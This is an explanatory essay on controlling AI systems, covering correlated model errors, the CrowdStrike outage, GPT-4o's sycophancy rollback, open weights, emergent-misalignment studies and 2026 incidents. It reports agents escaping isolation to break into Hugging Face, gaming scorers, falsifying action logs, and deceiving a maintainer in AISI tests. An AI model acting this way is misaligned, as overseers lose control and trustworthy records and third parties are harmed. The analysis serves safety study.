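Raghavan has since argued that the danger is smaller than many people think. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) answer the objection that a shared algorithm could shut some applicants out of every job by pointing out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be left without one under any system. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one in three chance of being left out, whether or not the firms share a ranking. They add that a single algorithm might make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because the results depend on one ranking rather than on how many rankings interact. But they accept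 that several different algorithms can draw on more information than one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

These replies work for hiring because rejecting one applicant leaves the job open for another. Most technical failures don't benefit anyone else in this way. If a fault disables one hospital's computers, ambulances can go to another hospital, but if it disables every hospital's computers, that option is gone.

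### How often different models make the same mistakes

Using AI models from several companies, often recommended as a protection against monoculture, helps only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do with two sets of multiple-choice results, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When two models in the smaller set both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger set, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

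Part of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong answer is especially tempting, two models can both choose it without having much else in common. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. Among 38 models, including GPT-5.6, they still found more shared errors than chance would produce.

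They also looked for a way to identify models that fail differently. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much less space two models' answers took up when compressed together rather than separately, which indicates how many patterns the answers share. Shared errors on ten separate tests fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the most agreement possible. Choosing models this way might therefore roughly halve the shared errors above chance, but this is a correlation, and nobody has shown that it would prevent failures.

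A second opinion is much less useful when its errors are correlated with those of the first. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If three forecasters make errors of similar size, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by about 32% when the correlation is 0.2, but only by about 8% when it is 0.77.

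Majority voting is also less reliable when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Fifteen independent models that were each right only 70% of the time would have reached about 95% by majority vote. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the real models was right, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

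This matters for control because developers increasingly use one model to check another, which makes the checker the sensor in the feedback loop. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrates weaker models because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. Suppose that a system and its checker each miss 1% of dangerous cases. If their errors are independent, both miss one dangerous case in 10,000. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, both miss about one in 330.

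However, correlated errors are also easier to predict, because someone who knows which questions one model gets wrong can make a good guess about the other models' errors. Correlation makes a flaw more dangerous until someone discovers it and easier to deal with afterwards, so a lot depends on finding it before it does harm.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike caused a clear example of a shared failure on 19 July 2024. Its Falcon software looks for attacks by comparing a computer's activity with patterns the company sends out. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a type of pattern introduced that February had 21 fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

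For months this made no difference, because the 21st field always contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the software never looked for the missing value. All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard there, and so did the first updates that CrowdStrike sent to customers. Then a new pattern required a specific value in the 21st field. The program that checked updates before release was also written for 21 values, so it approved the pattern. When Falcon tried to read the missing value on customers' machines, it crashed, and because it ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed too.

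Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

The variety of contexts had little to do with CrowdStrike's failure to foresee the crashes. Computers in airports and banks crashed for the same reason, and the company would very probably have found the flaw by loading the new file onto a single test machine. It has since changed its procedures to test every new pattern.

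Withdrawing the update was much easier than repairing the damage. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and reversed it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Machines that connected after that were safe, but those that had already crashed often couldn't receive the correction. GeekWire reported that the fix was to start each affected machine in safe mode, a stripped-down version of Windows, and delete the faulty file. Staff had to do this by hand on each computer unless they could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. If each repair took 15 minutes, one person would need more than 1,000 years of full-time work to repair 8.5 million machines.

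CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the company introduced automated repairs on 22 July. The number of Windows installations online had reached more than 97% of the previous week's level by the evening of 24 July, and about 99%, which is within normal variation, by the evening of 29 July. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so they make the recovery look somewhat faster than it was. Even by these figures, returning to normal took almost 11 days, about 200 times as long as withdrawing the update. The failure had disabled the channel CrowdStrike would normally have used to correct it.

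CrowdStrike could have limited the damage without foreseeing the flaw. It already released new versions of its software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It applied neither precaution to the pattern updates because it wanted to keep up with attackers. It now sends these updates to a small group of machines first and lets customers decide when to install them.

Testing an update on a small number of machines first works because the copies are alike. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to 1,000 machines, most of them would have crashed almost at once, and the company could have held the file back from the millions of others. A flaw that crashes only 1 machine in 10,000 would have a 90% chance of escaping a trial of that size, but it would crash only about 850 of the 8.5 million machines. A small trial tends to catch the flaws that would affect the most copies.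 It can't catch a flaw that stays hidden until a certain date, or one that nobody thinks to measure.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI ran into the measurement problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, excessively flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had rated with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Demetis and Lee could reasonably cite this as an effect that no single part explains.

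OpenAI's standard tests of the update generally looked good before release, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But none of the tests specifically measured flattery, and people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly, so a trial with ten times as many users would have had the same weakness. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, which gave OpenAI some warning but not a clear forecast. The company released the update anyway because the numbers were positive.

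The update started reaching users on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem. Late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started a rollback to the previous version everywhere, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version first and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people a week used ChatGPT at the time, "across every culture and context".

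OpenAI could roll back the model without knowing how it had affected each user, although step four implies that this variety of users should have made the problem very hard to control. OpenAI only needed to notice the problem, to have kept the old version and to have access to the computers running the model. Users didn't have to repair anything. However, the rollback couldn't undo what people had already done on the model's advice, and OpenAI gave no estimate of how many had acted on it.

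### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw the update because ChatGPT runs on computers under its control. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. It can delete the download page, but existing copies will still work. People who have copies can also train the model further, for example to remove its safeguards. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to take copies down but couldn't retrieve them all.

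Asking people to delete a released model is unlikely to remove every copy. If 1,000 people hold the model and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it on request, the chance that all of them do so is about 1 in 23,000. A single remaining copy is enough to make more, so a released model, like the *Cactoblastis* moth, can spread again after a nearly complete removal.

The same arithmetic is also an argument for openness. If each of 1,000 independent holders has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw, at least one of them will almost certainly find it. Unlike the users of a hosted model, holders can also repair the flaws they find without waiting for the developer. But attackers can search for flaws too, and repairing one copy doesn't automatically repair the others.

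Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used open-source encryption program OpenSSL, supports both sides. Two teams found it independently in 2014, and the program's maintainers published a fix the same day they announced the flaw. But the maintainers had missed the flaw for two years, and about 300,000 servers were still vulnerable two months after the announcement.

The table compares the three arrangements.

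| | Hosted model | Connected software | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | CrowdStrike's Falcon | LLaMA after the leak |
| Who receives a bad update | All users of the model | All connected machines that accept it | Only holders who install it |
| Can the maker withdraw it? | Yes, in about a day | Yes, but it may have to repair machines separately | No |
| Can outsiders repair it? | No | Sometimes, as when staff deleted the faulty file | Yes |

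Central control can spread a bad change to every user at once. As the table shows, OpenAI delivered the bad version everywhere through the same channel it later used to restore the old one. An open-weight model doesn't change unless its holder changes it, so no developer can spoil every copy overnight. Central control also depends on the owner's willingness to act. If OpenAI had decided that flattery was good for business, its users could have complained or left, but they couldn't have restored the old version themselves.

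Even if a model's maker can't withdraw it, others may still be able to control it. Large models need expensive hardware, most people use them through companies that a government can regulate, and courts can punish harmful uses. These measures can limit what most copies do. They are much weaker when a single misused copy could cause a catastrophe, because control then requires preventing every such failure.

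### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to control a technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* summarises it as a conflict between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control, and Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* describes it as a trade-off between knowing a technology's impact and being able to influence it easily. When a technology is new, people could still change it, but its harmful effects aren't yet clear enough to guide them. By the time wide use makes those effects clear, so many businesses and habits depend on the technology that changing it is difficult.

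The dilemma says that people lack foresight when they most need it. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, argued that people should therefore preserve their ability to control a technology after it has matured. They should prefer decisions that are reversible, flexible and corrigible, meaning easy to correct if they prove mistaken. He recommended this instead of better forecasts, and he did not conclude that technology is uncontrollable. His argument contradicts step four, because someone who can easily correct a mistake doesn't have to foresee it.

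Reversibility can determine whether a technology is worth releasing. Suppose that a technology brings benefits of 10 a year for ten years but has a 20% chance of also causing harm of 60 a year, and that nobody can tell whether it will cause the harm until the first year is over. If the release is irreversible, the expected total is 100 − 0.2 × 600 = −20, so it is better not to release it. If people can withdraw the technology after a year, the harm stops there, and the expected total is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (10 − 60) = 70. Even if keeping the technology correctable halved its benefits, the expected total would be 29, and the release would still be worthwhile.

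The GPT-4o rollback fits Collingridge's advice well. OpenAI had kept the previous version and could restore it quickly, so the problem it had failed to foresee lasted days instead of years. CrowdStrike followed his advice only in part, because its update was easy to reverse but the resulting crashes were not. This suggests that people should consider how easily they can reverse a decision's effects, as well as the decision itself. An engineering ethics textbook chapter, *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, tells designers to provide ways to halt or recall a product and to avoid products that may cause irreversible harm.

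Releasing a model's weights while its effects are still uncertain goes against his advice. A developer can host a model first and publish the weights later, but it can't take back weights it has published. OpenAI took a similar approach in 2019, when it published its GPT-2 model in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and watched for misuse between releases. Supporters of open weights can reply that depending on one company's hosted model is also hard to reverse, because the company may raise its prices or withdraw a model that people need. That is a good reason to keep alternatives available, but it doesn't make a dangerous model any easier to recall.

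Collingridge's remedy also depends on noticing the harm in time. In the example, if the harm took eight years to appear, the expected total would fall from 70 to zero, and the ability to withdraw the technology would have almost no value. OpenAI noticed obvious flattery within days. A gradual loss of skill or judgement among users might take years to detect, and by then they might not want the technology withdrawn. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many people objected that it restored the old one for paying users within days. OpenAI was still technically able to withdraw the model, but users' objections had made that harder to do.

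Collingridge counted competition, long lead times and large scale among the causes of such inflexibility. Competition is probably the hardest to deal with, because a company that pays to keep its product correctable may lose customers to one that doesn't. A rule that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage, but governments rarely make such rules early. Andrews observes in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that legislators and officials often want evidence of harm before they act. He suggests that society often tries to prevent harm after an innovation is introduced but before it is widely deployed, and he recommends observing and testing new technologies early.

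Late control is difficult but not always impossible. One of Andrews's examples is chlorofluorocarbons, gases that manufacturers had used in refrigerators and spray cans for decades before chemists warned in 1974 that the gases could damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them, and almost all production had ended by 2010. The restrictions worked partly because fairly few companies made the gases and those companies could develop substitutes. The gases already in the air will take decades to break down, and scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until around 2066.

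## What AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show about surprise and control

OpenAI did not foresee how flattering its April 2025 update would make GPT-4o, but it could restore the old version, and the model did nothing to prevent this. The case raises three separate questions: whether anyone foresaw the behaviour, whether people could correct it, and whether the system resisted correction. Step four suggests that surprising behaviour should be hard to correct even when the system doesn't resist correction.

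### A model trained to write insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the study, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as its training would suggest. But about 20% of its answers to a set of questions unrelated to code were also misaligned, meaning they conflicted with what the model's developers or users would want. For example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

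*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two comparison datasets from the original study, one of secure code and one of the same insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither made models broadly misaligned in the original tests, so flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model had learned something about intentions, since only the unrequested flaws implied bad intentions.

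Experts don't seem to have expected this. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) reports that AI experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict the result. This account is second-hand, but OpenAI researchers also found the result surprising. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues explain that people would describe the training in terms like "producing insecure code" and its effect in terms like "being generally evil", and nothing in the first description suggests the second.

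The effect is less general than the 20% figure suggests. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that this figure comes from eight questions chosen afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. They also trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, twice each, and only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times.

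But harmless training data can have a similar effect. *Position* (2026), a paper on the need for stronger evidence in misalignment research, describes models fine-tuned on unusual but harmless preferences. One set of aesthetic preferences led to misalignment in 5.88% of coherent answers, and a set of scatological ones in 4.52%. Those rates are comparable to some that other researchers found with malicious data. They may be partly inflated, because the AI judge could mistake strange tastes for bad intentions. If the rates are right, though, developers can't prevent the problem just by removing malicious examples.

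### How well retraining works

Correcting the fault was much easier than foreseeing it. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous case. A similar amount of correct health advice, unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5%. The researchers didn't have to find or explain each bad answer. They warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove. On a wider set of tests, some behaviours did not return fully to normal.

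*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reason for caution about such quick recoveries. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, models repeatedly became misaligned and recovered. This suggests that a recovered model can relapse if later training includes bad data, so developers would need to keep testing it. It doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' result, which came from a different experiment.

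Dubiński and colleagues retrained misaligned models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, after which GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when they told it to format its answers as Python code, which resembled its original training, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that instruction. Even a tester who tried this format and sampled 100 answers would see no misaligned answers about two times out of three.

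The hidden effect was much larger when researchers mixed good and bad examples from the start. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual questions but 22.3% of the time in the code format. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on recipes, and the 20% that were for fish dishes contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

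This strongly supports steps two and three, because the same model behaved very differently in two contexts, and few testers would think to ask about fishing trips. It supports step four only slightly, because retraining also reduced misalignment in the code format, though not to zero. The model did not adjust its behaviour to escape the retraining. The remaining misalignment was a fault that the correction had not reached, like the hidden but unresisting disorder that Wiener compared to an Augustinian devil.

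### Learning to predict the surprise

Researchers soon learned to predict some of what had surprised them. Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o's activations, the numbers a neural network calculates as it processes text, and found a pattern they named the "toxic persona". In the original model, it was most active when the model processed speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were malicious, while ordinary tests still showed no misaligned answers. Developers could therefore use it as an early warning.

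Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the test questions, measured before harmful fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards.

The timing of the problem also makes it easier to avoid. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that misalignment usually appeared after a model had nearly finished learning its task. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it with at least 90% of the task learned. In the other two, they would have had to stop at 75% and 87%. They couldn't save intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but when they made each training example change the model much less, 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task.

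Step three is the claim that nobody can foresee a system's total effects, but failing to foresee an effect in 2025 doesn't prove that nobody could have. However, researchers use these methods to predict a fault they already know about. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can behave quite differently, and that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. A developer who tracks only the overall rate could therefore miss an unexpected change.

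### Automated repairs

In August 2026 Anthropic published a study in which its model Claude worked on correcting ten kinds of alignment failure, one at a time, including deception, flattery and violations of privacy. For each, Claude read the research literature, proposed a training method, tried it on another model, measured the result and started again. This is a feedback loop that corrects a model's behaviour. A monitoring agent checked every method before Claude could run it, and the researchers rejected any that damaged the model's general abilities.

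Across the ten failures, Anthropic found that the repairs closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score. If a model started with 60 points out of 100, the weakest repair would raise its score to about 70 and the strongest to about 98. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. Anthropic acknowledges that this comparison favors Claude, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas.

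The company then gave Claude Sonnet 5 a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, before most of that model's alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. So a weaker system substantially corrected a stronger one. This doesn't contradict Yampolskiy's claim that nobody can predict all of a more capable system's decisions, but it shows that some correction is possible without such predictions. Faster repairs would also shorten the delay in the feedback loop, which matters most when a problem is growing.

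Developers had not intended any of the ten failures, but someone had noticed each one and built a test for it. Anthropic notes that some failures may be too rare or too new to have tests, and it did not check whether the repairs would last through extensive further training. A monitor, itself a Claude model, also flagged Claude for trying to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 research transcripts (2.4%). Since models from the same company tend to share errors, the monitor may have missed some attempts.

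### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It gave each AI agent a problem from a collection called ExploitGym. The developers had tested the barriers meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, and assumed that they worked. But about 1,200 agents managed to communicate, and some 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

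These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it, although the company could remove non-public information from their report. They found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

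Most of the agents involved had been given problems they couldn't solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and that these accounted for 93% of the problems the agents discussed. The agents looked for ways to cheat. They believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained each answer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the program worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores. Even someone who expected the agents to cheat would have struggled to predict an attack that depended on the agents misunderstanding the test.

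OpenAI had evidence of a problem long before it understood it. Agents first gained unauthorised internet access on 26 May, 54 days before the security alert that led to the discovery. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with a related failure in early July didn't know how significant it was. They repaired the affected system, which also erased the agents' messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were communicating again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs the company missed or failed to act on.

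Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the attack the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI made the connection when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and found that they already had been.

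OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. Activity had dropped sharply by 13 July because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators, and because the attack had revealed little about the scoring program. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 19 July.

In the feedback model, this was a sensor not connected to an actuator. Delay mattered because the agents' cooperation grew quickly. More than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of its first message on 8 July. If this took three hours, their number doubled about every half hour. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At that rate, the number of agents would roughly double before the pause.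 In July, the alert came 11 days after the first message.

OpenAI also says that a monitoring system it now uses would have sent an alert more than a day before the break-in. In later tests, the instructions and software that surround its public product made agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. The company made both assessments after it knew what to look for, so they may be too optimistic. But if they are even roughly right, effective controls were available in July, and the agents were uncontrolled because OpenAI had left those controls switched off.

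At least 20% of the agents the investigators studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries. These records serve as a sensor in the control loop, and an opponent that corrupts a sensor can do far more damage than random shocks, so even small-scale tampering is worrying. In the cases the investigators saw, however, the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the automated scorer rather than people. Some agents refused to join the attack because it was unethical, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data.

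### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a smaller incident later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

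The test conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, so the agents didn't have to escape from anything. It hadn't told them to avoid deceiving people, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. AISI says it didn't expect what followed to be so severe, and that it can't yet tell how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

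The actions began on 25 July, and general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of that alert, so stopping the agents took much less time than noticing what they were doing, as it had at OpenAI.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The five remaining models took none in 44 runs. This suggests that the model mattered as well as the test. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and this weakens the comparison.

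### Complexity, agency or bad engineering

Demetis and Lee could fairly cite the Hugging Face attack as an example of interaction between agents producing something no designer planned. Nobody assigned the attack to any agent, and Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability, even a long-running one, probably couldn't have achieved some of what the group did. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Copies of the same model tend to respond alike to the same invitation, so this was also a correlated failure. Anthropic has also found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents do. But interaction can't be the whole explanation, because the most serious conduct in the British tests came mainly from one agent.

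The agents' persistence fits the view that goals are the main obstacle to control. When OpenAI's repair erased their messages, agents found another way to communicate. A Hugging Face employee says in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious. That is evidence against malice but not against agency, because the goal of passing a test was enough to drive the attack. One of the investigators called the attack surprising and a "major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

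Bad engineering also explains why nothing stopped the agents sooner, though not why they kept looking for a way through. OpenAI set problems that its agents couldn't solve, didn't use its best monitoring, and restarted the tests without understanding the earlier warnings. AISI gave some agents faulty instructions that made its challenge appear impossible without going beyond the rules. But AISI found that agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the information they needed to solve the challenge properly. According to CyberScoop (2026), OpenAI concluded that its own incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

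The incident can also be read more pessimistically, as early evidence for Yampolskiy's argument that people can't safely control a much more capable system. The agents exploited flaws OpenAI didn't know about in barriers it had tested, which is the kind of surprise he expects. More capable agents would presumably find more such flaws, so the incident makes his conclusion somewhat more probable. But it can't establish a claim about every possible controller. These agents were not superintelligent, and OpenAI eventually shut down their runs even though it hadn't predicted their actions.

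Experiments that change one condition at a time could help separate these explanations. Researchers could run the same agents on the same problems, alone and in groups, inside a fully simulated network. If serious misconduct appeared only in groups, interaction would be the best explanation. If it disappeared once every problem had a permitted solution, the faulty tests would be the main cause. If agents still looked for forbidden routes when working alone on problems with permitted solutions, that would favour the explanation based on goals.

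The most important test for control would be to tell agents that their run is about to end and see whether they try to prevent it. Cheating on a score is only weak evidence that an agent would resist shutdown. If more capable models resisted more often, despite good monitoring and well-designed tasks, Yampolskiy's case would be much stronger.

Evidence from real incidents would help too. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to record such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers, to find out what "motives" led to the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. OpenAI has already found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of its systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. This finding connects the explanations, because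 a mistake in how developers reward a model can give it the persistent goals that later make it hard to control.

### What a pause can control

After the incident, OpenAI isolated the weights of the main model involved and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models it intended to release. By late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company says work on new safeguards caused significant costs and delays.

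Meanwhile, OpenAI used smaller training runs and tests to check how its models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. It let some research resume gradually, while other work had to wait for further upgrades. It also began to require monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools during reinforcement learning or tests. For Astra, a newer class of models that may be capable of more serious cyberattacks, the rule covers all tool use.

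The pause is an example of withdrawal. It didn't require OpenAI to predict what the agents would do next, or to decide whether complexity, agency or bad engineering was to blame. But the incident suggests that withdrawal was easier than bounding. OpenAI could stop its models once it understood what was happening, whereas in July its barriers had failed to keep agents within their limits while they were running. The new monitoring is an attempt to bound them better, and the pause doesn't show whether it will work.

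OpenAI was able to pause the models because it hosted them. A developer loses that option once other people have downloaded a model's weights, and would also lose it if somebody stole the weights or an agent copied them to a computer elsewhere. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Someone who wanted the agents to attack would have no reason to pause them. The owners of targeted systems could still fix flaws in those systems and cancel stolen credentials, but these measures protect one target at a time.
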